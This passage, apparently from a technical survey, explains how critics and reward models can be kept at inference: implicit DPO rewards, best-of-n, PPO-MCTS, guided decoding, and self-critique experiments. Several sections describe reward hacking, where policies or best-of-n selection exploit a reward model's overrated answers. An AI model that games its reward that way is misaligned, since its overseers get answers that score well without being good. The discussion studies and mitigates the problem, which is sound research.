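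However, the trained policy only approximates the target distribution, which may be one that no setting of the network's weights can produce. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse but should otherwise behave as before. A filter that recognises every curse achieves this exactly. A network that converts scores into probabilities gives every token at least a tiny probability, so training can make curses very rare but not impossible.

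Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), later refined the argument by changing what counts as evidence in this Bayesian update. It replaces the original paper's assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward with the assumption that the policy makes the best trade-off between the reward and the reference model. So the weights contain a compromise between what the critic scores highly and what the reference model would have written.

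### Why developers leave the critic out

Liu and colleagues document the practice but not the developers' reasons for it. The explanations below are therefore inferences, although several are based on documented properties of critics.

The extra computation is a good reason not to use best-of-n on every request, but a weak reason not to have a critic score the one answer that the user will see. Computation grows roughly with a model's parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes, so InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model needs about 3% as much computation to read an answer as the 175-billion-parameter policy needs to write it. Fernandes and colleagues also describe feedback models as cheap to query once trained. Picking the best of 16 answers takes about 16.5 times as much computation as writing one, and nearly all of the increase comes from writing the other 15.

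Delay is another plausible reason. The reward model scores only finished answers, so a program that waits for the score can't show the answer as the policy generates it. This doesn't explain why the value network is missing, since it evaluates unfinished text. Developers may regard the value network as a by-product of training. It also predicts the reward for an answer completed by a particular policy, so a developer who updates that policy would need to update the value network too.

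A third possible reason is that the critic's scores are least reliable on the kind of answers the trained policy produces. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs that produce a wrong score), and that a model optimised against a reward model can exploit them. If the policy has learned to write long answers because the reward model scores them too highly, the same reward model will make the same error at inference. This is a serious objection to reusing the critic from training, but a weaker one to using a different critic, especially one with different training data.

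The original critic may also become less useful as training succeeds. In the three-answer example, picking the better of two answers from the reference model raises the expected reward by 0.41. After optimal training with β = 0.5, picking the better of two answers from the trained policy adds only 0.19, because the policy already gives the best answer 80% of the time.

### Systems that kept a critic

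None of these reasons makes the critic's absence necessary for learning from feedback. Fernandes and colleagues treat decoding with a feedback model as an equal alternative to training with one. Decoding with a feedback model may be the only option if the developer can't change the weights, or if the feedback arrives after training.

Google's dialogue model LaMDA, from 2022, had its critic in the same network as its generator. Crowdworkers rated its responses for safety and for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. The model then learned to write good responses and to predict the ratings. In general form, the loss for an answer *y* with feedback *f* is

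$$-\log P_\theta(y, f \mid x) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \log P_\theta(f \mid x, y)$$

The first term on the right trains a generator, and the second trains a critic. At inference, LaMDA discarded candidate responses whose predicted safety was below a threshold. The critic was literally in the model's weights, but the system still had to compute a rating for each response.

A critic can also be useful without choosing among answers. Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2019 chatbot by Hancock and colleagues that used an additional model to estimate how satisfied the user was. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the chatbot asked the user for feedback, which became training data.

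### What the policy alone cannot provide

Suppose the policy writes, in an answer for a child, that people landed on the moon in 1968. A critic that checks dates could give this answer a low score, and the program could then sample another answer, add a warning or send it to a person for review. The probability that the policy assigns to an answer is a poor substitute for that score, because a correct answer in unusual words can be less probable than a common mistake.

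Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero point, so a single threshold might reject good answers to one prompt and pass bad answers to another. LaMDA's threshold was easier to justify because crowdworkers had labelled whether individual responses were safe.

A critic at inference also lets developers change the criteria without retraining. The moon-landing answer scored 7 out of 10 on its rubric despite the wrong date. Doubling the weight on false facts would reduce its reward to 7/13, or 0.54, and a judge using the rubric at inference could apply the change to the next request. The policy's parameters would still reflect the old rubric. Developers can sometimes compensate with new instructions in the prompt, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering, but they have to find wording that works.

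Without the critic's score, developers also lose a way to diagnose bad answers. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly, and the score helps distinguish these failures. If a bad answer scores high, the target is at fault. If it scores low, the policy may have missed the target, or may have drawn one of the poor answers that the target still allows.

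### Recovering the critic's scores

The formula behind DPO recovers the reward from an optimal policy's probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. With β = 0.5, it gives these implicit rewards in the three-answer example:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Policy probability | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
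| Logarithm of their ratio | −2.61 | −0.61 | 1.39 |
| Implicit reward, after multiplying by β | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

The implicit rewards differ by 1 from each answer to the next, like the true ones. The missing constant differs between prompts, so the method can only compare answers to the same prompt. Someone who doesn't know β would still get the right order and proportions.

The policy's probabilities alone do not show which answer training favoured. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, a common one with a reference probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and a rare one with a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the common answer 77% of the time, despite its lower reward. Comparing the policy with the reference model shows that training favoured the rare answer, whose probability rose from 10% to 23%.

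Real training stops before the optimum, and the implicit critic's scores can then put answers in the wrong order. Suppose a run on the three-answer example ends with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. The expected reward has risen from 0.70 to 1.25, so the run has succeeded by the usual measure. But the critic's scores, which are the logarithms of the ratios, are now −0.51, −0.69 and 1.01, so the second answer ranks below the first despite its higher reward.

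Scores from a DPO policy can be unreliable even though DPO fits them directly to labelled pairs. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated when the reference model gives an answer a very small probability, and undefined when that probability is zero. Small errors also add up over a long answer. If a substitute reference model gives every token 1% less probability than the real one, a 200-token answer gains about 2β and a 100-token answer about β, so the longer answer's score rises more regardless of quality.

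Evaluating an answer this way also takes more computation than running the missing reward model would, because the reference model has to process the answer. InstructGPT's reference model was about 29 times as large as its reward model.

### A test on agents

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful these scores are in practice for agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools, browsing websites or talking to customers. Having people judge every step of such a task is expensive, and an agent can't always retry a step, for example after it has sent an email.

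Agents also require a change to the theory. When a model only writes text, its choice of token completely determines the text it will see next. An agent that searches for a flight doesn't know what the search will return. Oh and colleagues show that the log-probability ratio then no longer equals the reward, but does equal the advantage of an action *a* in a situation *s*:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

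$Q^*$ is the value of taking the action and then continuing optimally, and $V^*$ is the value of the situation before the agent chooses. Both account for the KL penalty. The advantage, called progress advantage, therefore measures how much the choice helped, without giving the agent credit for an easy situation.

The formula is exact only if the policy is optimal under a KL penalty. Oh and colleagues extend it to algorithms that use clipping instead, by assuming that every probability stays close to its value under the reference model. But clipping in PPO limits how far the policy moves from a recent version in each batch, and many small moves can add up to a large one. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test whether a released model is near its optimum.

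In the main experiment, an agent made eight attempts at each task, and the method chose one. The agents were Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with their publicly available earlier versions as reference models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with Gemma first and Qwen second:

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Average attempt | Attempt chosen by progress advantage | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
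| Tool use over several turns (BFCLv4-MT) | 19.0 / 42.5 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.0 / 21.0 | 41.6 / 26.4 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| General tasks with tools (AgentDojo) | 48.5 / 94.8 | 38.8 / 89.0 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 34.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |
| Mean | 33.4 / 54.6 | 33.1 / 54.7 | 38.8 / 62.1 | 45.4 / 67.5 |

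Choosing attempts by progress advantage gained 5.7 points over an average attempt for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. ThinkPRM-14B, a reward model trained to judge steps of reasoning, averaged 33.6% and 54.9%, hardly better than a random choice, but it was not trained specifically for these benchmarks.

Sampling eight attempts and selecting one did no better than a single greedy attempt on BFCLv4-MT and did worse on AgentDojo. No selection method could have beaten greedy decoding on AgentDojo, because greedy decoding solved as many tasks as a perfect choice among the eight would have. Most of Gemma's gain on the shopping tasks came from random sampling, because its average sampled attempt already beat greedy decoding by 9.6 points. Oh and colleagues also chose the rule for combining token scores separately for each task, although they report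 that one fixed rule still outperformed the other methods.

They also tested whether the scores could tell successful attempts from failed ones on different tasks. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, progress advantage had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, did worse for three of the four models on the airline tasks but much better for three of the four on the retail tasks, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. These results compare different prompts, where the theory gives no guarantee, and 50 tasks is a small sample.

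Gemma and its reference model also scored airline attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73 respectively. So whatever training left in the weights was not limited to Gemma's own way of writing.

The clearest evidence about the reference model comes from a smaller experiment in which Oh and colleagues did the reinforcement learning themselves. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzle games, then selected one of 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, selection with the true reference model found a successful attempt for every puzzle. Selection with an earlier version of the model beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, the choice of reference model made little difference, and selection always did far worse than a perfect choice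 would have.

Training can therefore preserve much of the evaluation signal in the weights, at least for a simple game with a clear goal. Extracting it may be impractical for users, because companies rarely release the intermediate model that served as the reference. The experiments do not show how well implicit rewards from DPO would rank ordinary chat answers.

### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

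A model might also be able to judge answers when asked, without any comparison with a reference model. It may still make mistakes that it could recognise, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In a 3-SAT puzzle, a solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

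Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured this difference. They trained models of several sizes on human examples of answering a question, saying whether an answer has a flaw, and describing the flaw. Each model learned all three skills together, so it had the same knowledge available when judging as when writing. Most of the work concerned summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting.

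To put the skills on one scale, they measured each by the quality of the answers it leads to:

- Generation is the quality of an average answer.
- Discrimination is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- Critique is the quality of the better of two answers when people judge how serious the flaws in the model's critiques are.

When models chose among their own answers by discrimination or critique, the chosen answers were consistently better than average, except on tasks the models could not do at all. The models could therefore recognise some flaws they had not avoided. This ability has no effect in ordinary use, because someone has to run the model again to ask about its answer.

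The critiques also helped people find flaws. Labelers found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries on their own, and in 78% when they could see eight of its critiques. Some of the additional criticisms might have been wrong, so Saunders and colleagues also tested summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

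The relation between discrimination and critique was less consistent. Models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them for summaries and 3-SAT, but the reverse was true for addition and reading comprehension. In its own summary, OpenAI said more broadly that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that person's summaries often have them, so the gap need not mean that the model found a specific flaw that it didn't describe.

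This experiment is only indirect evidence about policies trained with RLHF, because Saunders and colleagues used only supervised training. Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap by teaching the generator to avoid the flaws the critic recognises. Saunders and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. The summaries also had no objectively correct quality score, and labelers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons.

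More recent measurements suggest that the gap depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on checking and generating factual answers, reviews several of them. One line of work proposes that repeated self-improvement "sharpens" a model until it generates as well as it verifies. A study by West and colleagues documents cases in which models generate better than they verify.

A third study found no gap when untuned Qwen-2 models answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* argues that this result does not rule out a gap for facts, and links it to facts that are already well covered. Even so, facts offer less room for easy checking than puzzles do. Without access to a reference work, a model must remember the year of the moon landing both to answer the question and to notice that 1968 is wrong.

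## What changes when a scoring model is kept at inference?

The simplest way to keep a critic at inference is best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Four draws all miss the best answer with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so best-of-4 returns it 59% of the time, up from 20% for a single draw. It returns the worst answer only when all four draws produce it, which happens 6% of the time.

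Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. If no two answers have the same score, the probability of returning answer *y* is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

where *F*(*y*) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the example, this gives:

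| *n* | Best answer returned | Expected reward | KL divergence | log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 97% | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula in the last column is only an upper bound on the divergence, although Gao and colleagues, among others, treated it as exact. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true value by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, which is negligible for long chat answers. The error can be large for a yes-or-no question. If the two answers are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

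Best-of-n achieves its reward at close to the lowest possible divergence. In the example, the ideal KL-penalised policy with an expected reward of 1.53 has a divergence of 0.53, compared with 0.56 for best-of-4. Best-of-n also never multiplies an answer's probability by more than *n*, whereas an optimal policy with a small β has no such limit. In the earlier example of a judge that overrates rare bad answers, such a policy multiplied the odds of those answers by about 22,000.

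Each additional sample soon adds little. By the scoring model's scores, best-of-*n* beats a single draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, so the win rate is at most 80% with 4 samples and 94% with 16. Compute grows in proportion to *n*, although the program can generate the answers in parallel.

Sampling even a large number of responses, *n*, is worthwhile when a reliable test can identify the correct ones, but most requests come without such a test. For example, if a policy solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts will produce at least one correct solution 92% of the time, and the test can then pick it out.

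### Choosing among translations

Machine translation researchers were selecting outputs this way before chat assistants made it familiar. They call it reranking, because a second model reorders the list of candidate translations that the system produces. Fernandes and colleagues describe work from 2022 that used learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT for this. Some of these metrics compare a translation with a human reference, which doesn't exist for a new sentence, so reranking needs a version that judges a translation from the source sentence alone.

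Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids the missing reference by comparing the candidates with each other. It returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the rest of the set *C*:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y')$$

Here *u* is the metric, and *y*′ serves as the reference. Suppose the candidates for the Portuguese sentence about food are "The best food in the world is Portuguese", "The world's best food is Portuguese" and "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". If the metric gives 0.9 for the first and second, 0.6 for the first and third, and 0.4 for the second and third, the candidates' average scores against the others are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50. The first translation is selected, and the mistranslation ranks last because it scores low against the other two. The method fails when most candidates share the same error.

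Reranking 16 candidates requires 16 scores, while minimum Bayes risk decoding requires up to 240 comparisons. Either method can favour translations that the metric overrates, so an improvement on the same metric is weak evidence of better translation until people have judged the output.

### Why fragments are hard to judge

Best-of-n uses as much compute on an answer that went wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. A critic that could judge unfinished text would let the program switch to a different continuation earlier. The reward model, the obvious candidate, is unreliable for this because developers train it on finished answers. It might give "People went to the" a low score just for being incomplete, which wouldn't indicate how good the finished sentence would be.

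*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2025) examines two attempts to fix this. One trains a Bradley-Terry model on prefixes, assuming that each prefix of a winning answer should win too. In the paper's counterexample, the best of four answers beats the second-best, which beats two poor answers that start with the same words as the best one. That shared opening therefore wins one comparison and loses two against the second-best answer's opening, so the model learns to avoid the words that lead to the best answer.

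The other attempt, controlled decoding, scores a prefix by the average reward of the answers the base model would write from it. Suppose one opening leads half the time to an answer worth 6 and half the time to one worth −6, while another always leads to an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second opening and gives up the best answer. Rashid and colleagues consider this a defect, but whether it is one depends on how the rest of the answer is generated. If the base model finishes the answer unaided, the second opening is the better choice. If the critic also guides every later token well, the first opening could lead to the answer worth 6.

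Their own method scores each prefix by its best possible ending:

$$V(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1} \mid x)$$

Training on this rule makes a finished answer's score count towards all of its prefixes. But taking the maximum over many estimates tends to select one that is too high.

Like the scorer in controlled decoding, a PPO value network predicts the average reward over a policy's possible continuations. But its predictions are for the trained policy and include future KL penalties.

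### PPO-MCTS, step by step

Liu and colleagues combined the value network with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to plan moves in Go. In one of their examples, the model must continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The PPO policy's most probable next word is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. To choose a better word, PPO-MCTS explores a tree of possible continuations, repeating four steps:

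1. **Select.** The program follows the tree from the current text to a point it has not explored. At each branch it takes the token *a* with the highest value of
$$Q(s, a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$
where *Q* is the estimated reward after the token, *p* is the policy's probability for it, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*′) count the visits to the text before and after it, and *c* sets how much to explore.
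2. **Expand.** The policy supplies the *k* most probable next tokens at the new point, which become new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The value network predicts the reward from the new point, without the policy having to finish the text.
4. **Back up.** The program uses this prediction to update the averages and visit counts along the path it took.

Suppose "bad" has a probability of 0.6, an estimated reward of 0.2 and 7 visits, while "person" has a probability of 0.1, an estimated reward of 0.7 and 1 visit. With 9 visits to the current text and *c* = 1, "bad" scores 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425 and "person" scores 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The next round therefore explores "person", although the policy gives it a much lower probability. After a fixed number of rounds, the program picks a token according to the visit counts and repeats the search for the next token.

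The main results, from 2023, were these:

| Task and measure | PPO policy alone | Best-of-n | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone achieved | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative tone achieved | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Highest toxicity in 25 samples, average | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Dialogue, average reward | 1.718 | Not tested | 1.753 |

Human judges preferred the tone of PPO-MCTS texts to that of the plain policy's texts by 49% to 27% for positive texts and 47% to 29% for negative ones. But they more often found the plain policy's texts more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% for positive texts and 50% to 30% for negative ones. Judges rated PPO-MCTS less toxic in 27% of comparisons and the plain policy less toxic in 19%. In dialogue, PPO-MCTS had a win rate 5 percentage points higher.

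Best-of-n did badly partly because the value network was used to choose the final text. Liu and colleagues did not use the classifier that defined success for this, because they assumed it would be unavailable at inference. That makes the comparison between two uses of a value network fair, but the result is little evidence of how best-of-n performs with a good reward model. If the classifier had been used to choose among 50 texts, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chosen text would almost never have failed.

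It is also odd that a network that could not pick out positive texts could guide a search to them. But about 12 of the 34 points gained came from no longer sampling at random. With one round and one branch, PPO-MCTS can only take the policy's most probable token, and this setting already achieved a positive tone 64.1% of the time. The rest of the gain came as search increased, with the rate reaching 79.0% with 10 rounds and branches and 86.7% with 50.

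In dialogue, search guided by the reward model instead of the value network reached an average reward of 1.700, slightly below the 1.718 of the PPO policy without search. This result supports the argument about fragments.

The method is slow because each round runs both the policy and the value network. If the networks are the same size, 50 rounds per token take roughly 100 times as long as ordinary generation, or less if the program can reuse part of the previous token's tree. Best-of-50 with the same value network needs about as much computation but can run in parallel.

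### Cheaper guidance

Most other methods give up the search and adjust the probabilities of the next token directly. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model. For each of the *k* most probable tokens *v*, the program adds the token to the text, asks the reward model for a score, and computes

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w\, r([x_{<t}, v])$$

ARGS then takes the token with the highest total or samples according to the totals. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, it raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated its answers as better or tied in 64.33% of comparisons. The same reward model guided the text and measured the average reward, so the GPT-4 result is more informative. Raising the weight *w* too far lowered even the average reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight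 favours short-term reward, as one would expect if the reward model scores fragments inaccurately.

Two further methods use a critic that scores individual tokens. GenARM (2024) trains a second language model whose log-probabilities, summed over an answer, serve as the answer's reward. Because a language model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, one pass scores every possible next token. Alignment-aware decoding (2025) needs no training after DPO. It applies DPO's implicit reward one token at a time by favouring plausible tokens whose probability DPO raised the most relative to the reference model.

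| Method | What the critic scores | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Each likely next token, as if the text ended there | *k* reward-model passes per token |
| Controlled decoding | The average reward if the base model continues | *k* passes per token, or one per candidate block |
| Rashid and colleagues' method | The reward of the best possible ending | One pass per token |
| GenARM | Each token's share of the answer's reward | One pass per token |
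| Alignment-aware decoding | How far DPO raised each token's probability | One reference-model pass per token |
| PPO-MCTS | The average reward if the PPO policy continues | One policy pass and one value pass per round, for every token |

On a summarisation dataset, Rashid and colleagues measured 2.99 seconds per text for their one-pass critic and 19.4 seconds for the usual kind, which scores each candidate separately. Controlled decoding can also save computation by choosing among blocks of several tokens instead of single tokens. According to Beirami and colleagues, this block-by-block version of best-of-n generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

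### Why more samples can make answers worse

In best-of-n, the answer with the highest score is often one that the reward model scores too high, and a larger *n* makes such an answer more likely to turn up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

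Suppose a fifth of a policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and the reward model correctly scores them 1. The rest have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores almost all of them 0. The exceptions, which make up one in 1,000 of all the policy's answers, score 2.

| *n* | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
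| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The true reward peaks at 0.97 with about 24 samples, but a developer who watched only the reward model's scores would see steady improvement well past that point. This overoptimisation occurs even though the policy's weights haven't changed.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get. They measure the reward model's error by the average of its squared mistakes, ε², on answers from the reference model. They also need a measure of coverage, *C*, which is small if the reference model already gives reasonable probability to the answers of a better policy π*. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

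$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. More samples shrink the first term, because the program is more likely to find a good answer. They also enlarge the second, because it is more likely to find a mistake. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 with 100 samples and 0.5 with 2,500.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does lose this much, which an upper limit alone would not show. In the worst cases, even the ideal *N* leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3), while a better selection rule can reduce it to order ε. For an error of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. If π* never makes any answer much more probable than the reference model does, best-of-n with a well-chosen *N* is close to the best possible. These are worst-case results, and a particular reward model may do far better.

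Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-n than Block did in earlier work. They replace the average reward with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer is truly better than a draw from the reference model. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two such draws wrongly. Under these assumptions, no method that can only sample and score answers beats a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor, though drawing too many samples still makes results worse.

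The two papers are compatible. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as one loss each. It suits a chat product that developers judge by comparisons, but for medical advice the size of the error matters, so the average reward is the safer measure. The newer guarantee is also weak for the reward models developers have. Its main error term is roughly *N* times the share of wrongly ranked pairs. If a reward model ranks a quarter of pairs wrongly, this term reaches about 1 at *N* = 4, and the guarantee then rules nothing out because a loss in win rate can't exceed 1.

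### Hedged selection

Drawing fewer samples is the simplest hedge against unreliable high scores, but it also makes good answers harder to find. Other rules keep drawing samples but give the highest scores less weight.

Soft best-of-n chooses among the *n* answers at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where *r* is an answer's score. When λ is 0, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which sets a threshold for each prompt and accepts answers in proportion to how far they score above it. An answer that exceeds the threshold by twice as much as another is twice as favoured, whereas the exponential rule might favour it many times over. Sriraman and Block's method picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, such as the top 20 of 100 answers, regardless of how much the scores within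 that fraction differ.

The invented example shows what the difference can amount to:

| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 24 samples | 0.97 |
| Soft best-of-n, unlimited samples | λ = 3.3 | 0.78 |
| Inference-time pessimism, unlimited samples | Threshold at a score of 0 | 0.99 |
| Random choice from the top, unlimited samples | Top 20% | 0.995 |

Soft best-of-n does worst because a λ large enough to exclude the ordinary answers also strongly favours the overrated ones. With only 24 samples and a very large λ, it would match ordinary best-of-n. The example favours the last rule because the top scores here carry no information about quality. Where an exceptional score usually means an exceptional answer, choosing at random from the top fifth would often discard that answer.

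For a fixed setting, the last two rules guarantee a level of performance that does not fall as the number of samples grows. The setting still needs tuning. In the example, choosing from the top 1% would lower the true reward to 0.90, and choosing from the top 0.1% would lower it to 0. Huang and colleagues tested their rule on grade-school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell while the accuracy of their rule held steady. But Sriraman and Block observe that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in those experiments or needed fewer samples.

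Tuning requires some scores for true quality, for example from experts or from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune, the method by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of answers with both these scores and the reward model's scores, and finds the setting at which further optimisation stops helping. It can tune best-of-n, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of samples and closely approximates the optimal KL-penalised policy with a single setting. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the reward model was misleading only for the top 5% of scores. In that test, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once the number of samples reached around 50.

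HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as optimisation increases, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, if the good answers are those between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the reward model's scores, plus the top 0.1%, then returning the highest-scoring sample gives a good answer 20% of the time with one sample, 43% with 5, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000. The true reward therefore changes direction twice. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without it, a search for the turning point can stop at the wrong one.

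Combining several scoring models can also offset their individual errors. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) add up the scores of several models, using a small calibration set to choose the weights. A weight can be negative if a model tends to be wrong. In their simplified analysis, the benefit depends on how correlated the models' errors are. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models helps no more than two independent ones. Wang and colleagues extend the work of Jinnai and colleagues, who instead add a bonus for answers that resemble the other samples, an idea borrowed from minimum Bayes risk decoding.

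### Keeping the critic or training on its choices

A developer who likes the answers that best-of-n selects can train the policy to write them directly. In the basic form of this distillation, the policy learns to imitate the winning answer to each training prompt, as it would a demonstration. Meta did this for Llama 2. More direct methods use the known distribution of best-of-n as a target. When every answer is improbable, the formula at the start of this section simplifies to

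$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) \approx n\, F(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training a policy to match best-of-*n* with *n* = 4 should make a top-scoring answer four times as probable as it was under the reference model, and an answer of median score half as probable. The target depends only on how an answer ranks among the reference model's own answers, so exaggerated gaps between reward scores do no additional damage. Beirami and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 that distil best-of-*n* into a policy.

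For a busy service, distillation soon takes less computation than running best-of-n at inference. Suppose a developer distils best-of-16 with 100,000 prompts. This requires 1.6 million answers, plus the computation to train on the winners. Running best-of-16 for users instead requires 15 additional answers per request, so the additional answers exceed 1.6 million after about 107,000 requests. A research group with a few thousand difficult problems would never reach that point, and would do better to keep the scoring model.

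Distilling best-of-n into a policy doesn't produce quite the same system as keeping the critic at inference. The distilled policy only approximates best-of-n, and it learns from any overrated answers the critic selected. Without the critic, the program also has no score it could use to reject an answer. A developer can still run best-of-n again on the distilled policy. Reinforcement learning with GRPO already does something similar, since it also favours the better answers in a group.

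Experiments so far only partly show whether computation is better used in training or at inference. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning, but divergence measures how far the policy moves, not how much computation the answers require. Liu and colleagues continued PPO training for up to 500 steps instead of 100. For positive texts, the longer training achieved the desired tone less often than PPO-MCTS and made the text much less fluent. For negative texts, fluency was similar but success was still lower. That comparison didn't equalise computation either, and which method used less in total would depend on how many texts the finished system had to write.

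These experiments also used models that are now several generations old. PPO-MCTS ran on GPT-2, T5 and the first LLaMA, ARGS on LLaMA and OPT, and HedgeTune on Pythia. They show that a critic can improve a trained policy's output, but the size of the gains may not carry over to stronger policies, which make fewer easily corrected mistakes. The experiment by Oh and colleagues with Gemma4 and Qwen3.5, in which choosing among eight attempts beat an average attempt, is more relevant to the models of 2026. But it did not compare this method with using the additional computation for further training, a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning in a single attempt.

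## Can a model improve its answers by criticising them at inference?

A critic that returns a number can choose among finished answers, as in best-of-n, but the number doesn't tell the generator how to repair one. A written comment can. The generator writes a draft $y_0$, a critic κ writes a comment *c* on it, and the generator writes a revision $y_1$ with the prompt, the draft and the comment all in view:

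$$y_0 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x, y_0), \qquad y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_0, c)$$

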